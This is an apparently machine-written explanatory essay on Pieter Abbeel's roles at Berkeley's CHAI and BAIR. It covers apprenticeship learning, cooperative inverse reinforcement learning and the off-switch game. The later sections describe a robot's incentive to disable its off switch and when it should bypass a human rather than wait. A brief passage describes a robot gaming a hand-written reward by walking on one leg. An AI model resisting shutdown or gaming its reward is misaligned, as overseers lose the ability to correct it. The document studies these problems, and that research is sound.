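# Pieter Abbeel's role in Berkeley's CHAI and BAIR

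## Abbeel's posts at CHAI and BAIR, and the students he shared

Pieter Abbeel is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies robot learning, in which machines learn physical skills from human demonstrations and trial and error instead of following hand-written instructions. A native of Antwerp, he studied engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium. In 2008 he completed his doctorate at Stanford, where he was the AI researcher Andrew Ng's first PhD student, and joined the Berkeley faculty. The Association for Computing Machinery awarded him its 2021 Prize in Computing for his work on robot learning (ACM, 2022).

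Abbeel is on the faculty of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and is a co-director of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR). CHAI is a research centre for AI safety led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. BAIR is much larger and includes the university's AI professors and their students, whatever they work on.

CHAI and BAIR both frame much of their work in terms of reinforcement learning. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens. For a household robot clearing a dining table, it might give one point for each plate that reaches the dishwasher and subtract ten for each plate that breaks. A policy is a rule that tells the robot what to do in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns high reward, usually by trial and error. The robot clears the table many times, and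 the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. In "deep" reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the policy. The search does not account for preferences that the designer left out of the reward function. If the function has no term for wine on the carpet, spilling wine there does not lower a policy's score.

### The launch of CHAI

CHAI opened in August 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that had made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for that year. In a notice posted on 29 August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) gave the sum as $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that the centre, with full funding, could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on, so the grant could not cover the whole plan. He also had about $340,000 from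 the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust for himself and his students, but most of that money already had a use. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the answer.

The funder named four topics that the centre might take up. The first was value alignment, or making a machine's aims match those of people. The funder's example of a method was inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The second was how to define values with terms that are only partly observable or partly defined, such as "health" and "death". The third was the structure of human value systems, including the implications of people's inconsistency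 and limited powers of computation. The fourth was a set of conceptual questions about ideal value systems, trade-offs among people, and whether values stay stable over the long term. Only the first is plainly a robot-learning topic, and Abbeel had worked on it since his doctorate on apprenticeship learning (learning a task from a demonstrator).

Accounts of the launch usually call Abbeel a co-principal investigator, but Open Philanthropy listed seven people under the joint heading "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" without marking who was which. Abbeel, the roboticist Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. Abbeel's name comes first, but the Berkeley names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show that he had a larger role.

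In an American university the principal investigator answers to the funder for the research and the money, and a co-principal investigator shares some of that responsibility. Abbeel's role as co-principal investigator therefore shows that he lent the proposal his name and expertise and was willing to answer for part of it, but not that he set the agenda, hired staff or spent many hours at the centre. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant concern Russell and the field. It judged Russell a good communicator, and more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew. It also thought an academic centre would make it easier for newcomers to learn about AI safety and would help the subject win a place within machine learning. It still saw only a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and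 have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the funder's technical advisers.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* still lists Abbeel among its ten faculty, who include all of the original seven except Halpern. "Faculty" here means affiliation rather than employment, since several of the ten teach at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton, and Abbeel's professorship is in Berkeley's engineering department. His entry describes helicopter aerobatics, laundry folding and deep reinforcement learning at some length, and lists AI safety last among his current interests.

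### BAIR and its partners

At BAIR, by contrast, "human-compatible AI" is one of several themes that cut across research in computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning and robotics, according to AIhub's *BAIR blog* page. The page gives the lab's size as over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students. By November 2020, BAIR reported over 30 faculty and 200 graduate students and postdocs. The work of its 2026 doctoral graduates still included safety research, alongside robotics, language models, computer vision and AI for healthcare (BAIR, 2026).

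*Pieter Abbeel*, an undated profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, lists Abbeel as co-director of BAIR. He appears to have taken the post in 2016, the year CHAI opened. Trevor Darrell, a specialist in computer vision, founded BAIR and co-leads it, according to his speaker profile at the Embedded Vision Summit. Dragan also helped found it and sits on its steering committee. It is less clear what a co-director does from week to week. Professors run their own research groups within BAIR, so Abbeel does not supervise the research of his thirty colleagues. He directs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab, and Dragan has a group called InterACT. The co-directors presumably look after what the groups share, such as space, company relations and the lab's public face.

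Relations with companies are a large part of what the groups have in common. Under the BAIR Open Research Commons, firms pay membership fees and run joint projects with Berkeley students and faculty. Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung had joined by late 2020, and the partners had committed funding for more than twenty projects. The terms somewhat favour the university. Students lead project design, and their home departments must approve the research before it starts. Berkeley expects everyone to publish results openly and release code, and the two sides share intellectual property equally. The programme also includes "lablets", shared research spaces inside BAIR's 27,000-square-foot floor on the Berkeley campus. BAIR planned to house more than a dozen faculty and 120 students there, with an equal number of visiting positions for people from its other labs and from partner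 companies.

CHAI began with philanthropic money and a safety mission, while BAIR gets part of its income from the companies that build AI. Even so, they share staff and students. Mark Nitzberg is CHAI's executive director and BAIR's head of strategic outreach, Abbeel and Dragan have roles in both, and some of the doctoral students CHAI lists as its own describe themselves as BAIR students. Because of this overlap, a BAIR affiliation on a safety paper is no evidence that Abbeel had anything to do with it, and whom he advised is a better guide to his involvement.

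### The students he co-advised

Abbeel co-advised three of CHAI's former students. A Berkeley doctoral student may have two or three advisers, who share supervision of the thesis over several years.

Of the students Abbeel shared, Dylan Hadfield-Menell matters most to the history of CHAI. He came to Berkeley in 2013, three years before the centre existed, after a master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell advised him, and he finished in 2020. His research shifted from robotics towards AI safety, and he tried to build frameworks in which a machine is uncertain about the objective it is meant to pursue. He and his three advisers wrote the 2016 paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model of a robot that learns what a person wants while helping that person. *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, his MIT home page, lists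 him as an associate professor and head of the Algorithmic Alignment Group. The group studies the internals of AI systems, how to learn robustly from human feedback, and the social and multi-agent structures that oversight would need. Julian Yocum, one of CHAI's current doctoral students, studied under him at MIT before moving to Berkeley.

Thanard Kurutach studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, then began his doctorate in 2016 with Abbeel and Russell as advisers and graduated in 2021. His thesis, *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, uses "model" to mean a prediction of what will happen if the robot takes a given action. A robot with such a model can plan ahead instead of relying on trial and error alone. This work is more about competence than about whose values the robot serves, so a shared student is not proof of a shared safety project. CHAI lists Kurutach as a research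 scientist at Cruise, the driverless-car company, but that may be out of date, since CHAI still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor.

Olivia Watkins (2019 to 2024) is the clearest case of a student whose only formal link to CHAI's faculty was Abbeel. She is among CHAI's alumni, but Russell did not advise her. Her advisers were Abbeel and Darrell, two leaders of BAIR, and only Abbeel is on CHAI's faculty list. She studied human-in-the-loop learning, in which people guide a system while it trains, and more generally better ways for people to pass supervision and prior knowledge to AI agents. CHAI lists her as a member of technical staff at OpenAI.

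Jakub Grudzien Kuba, a doctoral student since 2022, is a similar current example. He lists inverse reinforcement learning among his interests, and his only named adviser is Abbeel. This makes him an exception at CHAI. Of the 21 graduate students on the centre's page, 13 have an entry that names a Berkeley adviser, and Russell advises or co-advises all of them except Kuba. The other eight entries don't name one, but the centre's current students are clearly Russell's far more than Abbeel's.

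Few of Abbeel's students joined CHAI, either. Some of his best-known doctoral students, including John Schulman, later a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chelsea Finn, now a professor at Stanford, do not appear among CHAI's alumni.

Co-authors can easily be mistaken for Abbeel's students. Rohin Shah and Smitha Milli both wrote papers with him on working out what people want from imperfect evidence, but CHAI's entries for them do not name him as an adviser. An adviser normally has years of regular contact with a student and a say in the thesis topic, while a co-author of a five-author paper may have contributed anything from the central idea to comments on a draft. Shah started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He is now a research scientist on safety at Google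 DeepMind. Milli was at Berkeley from 2017 to 2022 and then moved to Meta's research lab in New York, where they study systems that interact with people in feedback loops, including the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm.

The same caution applies to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*. Yoshua Bengio is the first author, and his many co-authors include Abbeel, Russell, Dragan and Darrell. It calls for combining technical safety research with governance that can adapt as AI systems become more capable.

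### OpenAI, Covariant and Amazon

Abbeel has rarely worked only for Berkeley. He was a research scientist at OpenAI during 2016 and 2017, which included CHAI's first year. In October 2017 he and three of his students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang, founded the company now called Covariant, which makes AI for warehouse and factory robots. He was still its president and chief scientist when ACM announced his prize in April 2022. He also co-founded Gradescope, an online grading service that began in 2014.

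He joined Amazon in August 2024 through a deal in which, GeekWire reports, Amazon licensed the startup Covariant's technology and hired its team. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, less precisely calls the deal an acquisition. His job at Amazon was in robotics until December 2025, when chief executive Andy Jassy put him in charge of the "frontier model research team". That group builds Amazon's base model, the general-purpose system from which the company makes its particular products. According to the letter to staff that Amazon published, Abbeel would also continue his robotics work.

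That post has since grown in importance. In 2026 Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division and closed the division's San Francisco site, but kept the research under Abbeel. Constantin reported that in July the company stopped developing most of its Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni, and moved resources to his team. On 1 December 2026 the team released its first large result, Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks whose weights anyone can download. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on an in-house programming test, the highest of the downloadable models it compared, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

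He seems to have kept his Berkeley professorship throughout. Fortune described him as a Berkeley professor in 2025, when he took over the Amazon team, and GeekWire did again in 2026. CHAI also still lists him as faculty. His BAIR co-directorship is less certain, because the CITRIS profile is undated and may well predate his move to Amazon. It still describes Covariant as one of his companies and doesn't mention Amazon.

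## What robot learning supplied

Long before they shared a research centre, Abbeel took from Russell the idea that a machine might work out people's goals by watching them. In 1998 Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers an agent's reward function from a record of what the agent does and senses, plus a model of its surroundings. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, one reason for studying the problem was that people and animals have no visible reward function, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it. Another was that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator may do better if it first works out what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

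Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander's 2018 explainer in The Gradient, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and those with small rewards in few places. This made the search easy to compute, but it didn't ensure that the chosen function was the true one.

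Abbeel took up the problem as Ng's doctoral student at Stanford. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a version of Ng and Russell's central step but changed the goal to finding a policy that would do about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function. Russell's work had therefore influenced Abbeel, through Ng, twelve years before *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, 2016) cited the 2004 paper.

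### How the 2004 algorithm works

Abbeel and Ng's main example was highway driving. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, lane choice and many other considerations. Both men could drive, but neither believed he could state exactly how much weight each consideration should get. In their experience, engineers adjusted such weights by hand until the machine behaved acceptably.

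The designer gives the algorithm a list of features, which are measurements of the current situation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, *R*(*s*) = *w* · *φ*(*s*), where *φ*(*s*) is the list of feature values in situation *s* and *w* is the list of weights. Only the weights are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

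The feature expectations of a policy, written *μ*, are the expected totals of each feature over time, with later moments counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9, the first moment counts in full, the next 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and so on, so no total can exceed 10. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward of a policy is *w* · *μ*. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

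Suppose there are just two features: whether the car is in the right-hand lane and whether another car is close ahead. The numbers below are made up.

| Policy | In the right lane | Car close ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 4 |
| Starting policy | 4 | 8 |
| Policy A | 4 | 1 |
| Policy B | 9 | 6 |

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights that put the expert's score furthest above that policy's, with the length of the weight vector limited to 1. In this example, the weights are 0.6 for the right lane and −0.8 for a car close ahead. The expert scores 1 and the starting policy −4, a margin of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, Policy A, which keeps well clear of other cars and scores 1.6, more than the expert.

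Next, the algorithm searches for weights that put the expert ahead of both policies found so far. The largest possible margin is 3, with a weight of 1 for the right lane and 0 for a car close ahead. Reinforcement learning with those weights produces Policy B, which stays in the right lane and often follows other cars closely. No weights then put the expert ahead of all three policies, so the loop ends. In practice, it stops once the margin falls below a small tolerance, *ε*.

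The designer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them. If the car chooses at random before each trip, with a 40% chance of Policy A and a 60% chance of Policy B, its average totals are 7 and 4, the same as the expert's. The match holds only on average, so no single trip has to resemble the expert's driving.

In practice, the learner's feature expectations, *μ*, will differ slightly from the expert's, *μ*<sub>E</sub>. The difference in reward is *w* · (*μ* − *μ*<sub>E</sub>). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is no larger than the length of *w* times the distance between *μ* and *μ*<sub>E</sub>. The length of *w* is at most 1, so if that distance is at most *ε*, the learner loses at most *ε* in reward. This bound holds for every permitted set of weights, which is why the algorithm works without being given the correct weights.

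Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop always ends. With *k* features and discount factor *γ*, the number of rounds grows no faster than *k*/((1−*γ*)²*ε*²) times a logarithmic factor. Watching 2*k*/(*ε*(1−*γ*))² × log(2*k*/*δ*) demonstrations is enough to succeed with probability 1−*δ*. Neither formula depends on the number of possible situations. If the features miss part of what the expert cares about, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest resulting error in the reward.

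### Tests on a grid and a simulated highway

The first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The expert was a computed optimal policy, and the algorithm was given its paths but not the rewards. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler ones. One copied the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and it needed fewer still when given the regions that held rewards. The two regional methods never reached that level because one rule per region was too crude.

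For the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic, so it had to change lanes or leave the road to avoid a crash. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first and then favoured the right lane, while in the "nasty" style he tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on 15 features, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

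The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. The nasty demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collision (with later moments discounted) and the learned policy 13.3%, though the policy spent much less time in the middle lane. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not score the results against one. The nasty case also shows that the method adopts the demonstrator's aim, even if it is harmful.

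### Matching behaviour without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng stated that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward function, and that their guarantee doesn't require it to. In the made-up example, the last set of weights gave tailgating a weight of zero. The mixed policy still matched the expert, who may have strongly disliked tailgating. But a car using those weights on a road with a crowded right lane would stay close behind a lorry for the whole trip.

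Features that never appear in the demonstrations are a worse problem. If no pedestrian ever walks on the highway, the expert's driving fits a reward for hitting pedestrians as well as it fits a penalty. The proof covers only the roads, traffic and starting conditions in which the expert drove, so it gives no assurance about driving in a town centre. This is the important limit for alignment, where much of the worry is about what a machine will do in situations nobody demonstrated.

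The theorem in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also fits poorly with the paper's reason for learning a reward function. The paper starts from the field's assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A true reward function would carry over to new places, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned one is true.

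### The helicopters

Abbeel's doctoral work put these ideas to a harder test on a radio-controlled helicopter about four and a half feet long. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a steep circle. Because exploring at random would have wrecked the helicopter, a human pilot flew it first, and the team built a model of its motion from the flight data. They then designed a controller in simulation and tried it on the helicopter. If the controller failed, they added the new flight data to the model and tried again, never needing more than three rounds. In one funnel the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, an accuracy that expert pilots could keep up for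 one or two circuits at most.

The 2004 algorithm did less well. The reward had 24 features, including position errors and sudden changes to the controls, and the team used the algorithm to find their weights from a pilot's flight. Controllers based on the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. Abbeel and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand, adjusting those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, when the first flip controller made the helicopter oscillate, they increased the penalty for changing the controls. They said this followed the algorithm's philosophy but not its strict form. The bound applies to the policies left at the end of the loop, so it did not protect against crashes during testing.

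By 2010, when Abbeel was at Berkeley, the group had changed its approach. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) inferred the path the pilot had meant to fly, not the pilot's reward function. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five. Simply averaging these flights would not have worked, because the pilot flew at a different pace each time and the average path might be physically impossible. The algorithm treated each flight as a noisy copy of one hidden path, stretched or compressed in time, and estimated the path and the timing together. The researchers then chose a reward that penalised deviating from that path.

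The helicopters flew whole airshows with this method. Flying the first show repeatedly and learning from the data cut the typical position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The team had repeatedly failed to write out a path by hand for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the learned path worked on the first attempt. The helicopter also made 25 landings with its engine off, all without damage. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

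So a machine could infer what a person was trying to do from several imperfect attempts, and then do it better than the person had. CHAI would later want something close to this from a household robot or an assistant. But the goal here was a flight path, and everyone involved could recognise a good flip. The work doesn't show that the same inference would succeed with goals that people find hard to state or judge.

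### A roboticist who changed subject

People as well as methods moved from robotics to alignment. Hadfield-Menell described his move in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). At the end of his undergraduate studies and the start of his doctorate, he worked on hierarchical robotics, which breaks a long task into layers of smaller ones. Towards the end of his first year at Berkeley, an adviser returned from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. Hadfield-Menell made alignment his main subject about a year later.

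He didn't name the adviser, but it was probably Russell, since he then said that he and Russell had started by asking what a good solution to value alignment would look like in theory. By his account, the change of subject came before CHAI opened, so the centre can't have caused it. The interview is good evidence that a student trained in robotics helped to build CHAI's theory, but nothing in it suggests that Abbeel prompted the change.

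Hadfield-Menell has said he often thinks of inverse reinforcement learning as a way to model behaviour by assuming that the agent has a goal. That assumption affects the model's predictions in new environments, which the 2004 guarantee does not cover.

### Written limits and learned rewards

Abbeel's Berkeley lab later studied safety in two different ways. In the first, a person writes the safety rule. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the robot a reward to maximise and a separate cost with a fixed limit. The cost might be 1 for each moment in an unsafe area. The algorithm improves the policy in small steps. At each step, it estimates how a slight change would affect reward and cost, then picks the change that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit and no small change would fix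 that, the next step only reduces cost. Because the estimates can be wrong, the policy can still exceed the limit, but only by a proven maximum amount that shrinks with the size of the step.

The team tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. One task rewarded running in a wide circle, but the safe area was narrower than the circle. The algorithm kept safety violations close to the limit throughout training, while a rival method repeatedly drifted above or below it. The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. With a penalty of 1, the ant largely ignored the safe area, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A limit is easier to set than a penalty, but it applies to the average over many runs, so a robot can obey it and still sometimes enter the unsafe area. A person must also know in advance what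 counts as unsafe.

In the second approach, people judge behaviour and the machine learns the reward from their judgements. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) built on a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A neural network adjusts its reward estimates so that preferred clips tend to have higher total rewards, and the robot trains on those estimates. To get more out of each answer, Lee and colleagues first let the robot explore by itself, so that the early clips would show varied movements worth comparing. Whenever the estimated reward changed, they also rescored all the robot's past experience instead of discarding it.

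In most of the tests, a program judged the robot's behavior using the task's true reward. With 1,400 comparisons on simulated walking and running tasks, the robot did as well as one trained directly on that reward. In the remaining tests, Lee and colleagues acted as the judges and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had achieved top scores by walking on one leg, but it used both after 200 human comparisons. An ordinary user would be harder to learn from than either researchers judging their own system or a program with access to the true reward.

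The scores from 2017 and 2021 are now only of historical interest, but the choice between the two approaches remains. People can inspect a written limit, but it doesn't cover dangers its author didn't think of. A learned reward can capture preferences nobody wrote down, though it also reflects the judges' mistakes.

Neither project credits CHAI in its acknowledgements. Achiam and colleagues thanked a security research programme backed by the National Science Foundation, the Berkeley Deep Drive centre and Siemens. Lee and colleagues listed the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, Tencent and Berkeley Deep Drive. They also thanked Olivia Watkins, the CHAI student whom Abbeel co-advised, for comments on their work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, lists CHAI and Berkeley Deep Drive among its funders.

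## Assistance games and the off-switch game

That acknowledgement of CHAI comes from a later revision. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan first posted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in June 2016, about two months before the centre opened, though Russell may already have been planning the centre by then.

The paper raises two objections to using plain inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning can infer that coffee earns a high reward. If it adopts that reward function as its own, it will fetch coffee for itself. The simple remedy is to fix the robot's goal as earning reward for the person, so that learning changes only its estimate of the person's reward function.

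The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as efficiently as if no robot were there, but an efficient person is often a poor teacher. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would show it where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. The robot might ask what the steam button does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states this objection mathematically. If every action that is best for the person's true goal is also best for some other goal, seeing one of those actions can't make the robot certain of the true goal, however reliably the person chooses.

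### The game in symbols

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the current situation *s*, from a set *S*. The human chooses an action *a*<sub>H</sub> from the set *A*<sub>H</sub>, and the robot chooses *a*<sub>R</sub> from *A*<sub>R</sub>. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>) gives the probability of each next situation *s*′. Both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*).

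The parameter *θ*, which comes from a set *Θ*, represents the human's preferences, such as how much the person likes coffee compared with tea. The human learns *θ* at the start, but the robot has only *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probabilities of the different starting states and preferences. The full description of the game is *M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*<sub>H</sub>, *A*<sub>R</sub>}, *T*, {*Θ*, *R*}, *P*<sub>0</sub>, *γ*⟩, where *γ* is the discount factor. Because the human and robot share the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't need to reward teaching or learning separately.

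The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. In most games where teammates have private information, finding that pair is extremely hard because each player's policy may depend on everything that player has seen. In CIRL, only *θ* is private, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that a single imaginary coordinator can replace the two players. The coordinator sees what both players see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule that covers every possible *θ*, such as one action for a human who prefers coffee and another for one who prefers tea.

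The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard single-agent problem in which part of the situation is hidden. It has |*S*| × |*Θ*| states, so 1,000 situations and 10 possible preferences give 10,000 states. The robot needs to track only the current situation and its current probabilities for *θ*, not the history of the game. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general one and lets researchers use existing POMDP methods. The problem is still difficult because the coordinator chooses among whole rules instead of single actions. The approach also assumes that the human and robot have agreed on a plan in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

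### Paperclips, staples and teaching

Apprenticeship learning is a special case of the game in which the human and robot take turns during a learning phase, then the robot acts alone during a deployment phase. If the human demonstrates the task like an expert, ignoring the effect on the robot, the robot's best reply is to use inverse reinforcement learning and then maximise reward for the average of the *θ* values that remain plausible. But an expert demonstration may not be the human's best reply to a robot that learns this way.

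The paper proves this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot initially treats every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

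| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert would make two staples. The robot would infer only that *θ* is below 0.5, assume the average value of 0.25, and make 90 staples. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own work by 0.02, but it shows the robot that the two preferences are nearly equal, which raises the value of the robot's work by 4.1. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − *θ*), so one of each is better when *θ* is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert would make one of each only if *θ* were exactly 0.5.

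Exhaustive calculation works for a problem this small. For larger ones, the paper reuses the feature expectations from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work, this time to choose the demonstration. The method first computes *φ*<sub>*θ*</sub>, the feature totals that the best behaviour for the true *θ* would produce. It then looks for the path *τ* that maximises

*φ*(*τ*) · *θ* − *η*‖*φ*<sub>*θ*</sub> − *φ*(*τ*)‖²

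The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second penalises paths whose feature totals differ from the target, and *η* sets the size of the penalty. A robot that matches the totals it observes will then behave roughly in line with the true preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested the method on a simulated grid. During the first half of each run, a demonstrator steered the robot. The robot then started from a random square and moved by itself, using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The team sampled 500 sets of reward parameters and compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations, using either 3 or 10 features. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching path visited both high-reward areas.

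Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by misjudging *θ*, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated and true rewards (*p* < 0.0001 for each). In a follow-up test, the robot lost the least reward when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately error-prone. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

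Both demonstrators were programs, and the teaching program knew how the robot would learn, so the experiment measures what a well-informed teacher could gain, not how ordinary people teach. Hadfield-Menell described a related danger in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. A person could use moves in a maze as an arbitrary code for their preferences, which would convey far more than solving the maze normally. But if the robot decoded the moves differently, nothing would limit how badly it might behave. He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and said that building current systems this way would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

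### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

The second paper by the same four researchers came out of an argument about off switches. Hadfield-Menell recalled that when Russell spoke to AI researchers about existential risk, people often brought up turning a dangerous system off. But a robot with a fixed goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it while switched off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. The team also wanted to bring into their framework a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

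*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues), posted in November 2016 and presented at a conference the next year, models a robot with one possible action and three choices. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's payoff from the action is the action's value to the human, *U*, which the human knows and the robot doesn't.

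Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *U* is the action's value, waiting for a rational human is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), while deciding alone is worth the larger of the average *U* and 0. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth strictly more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

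The result depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the switch were instead triggered at random, for example by lightning, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, which can never exceed the higher of the two.

If the human errs with the same probability *e* whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad. With equal stakes, a robot that favours acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure of the action should therefore wait only if the human's error rate is below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch.

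For a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they derived the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain about the action's value and the human's choices closely follow that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

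In the team's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so a designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible.

### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

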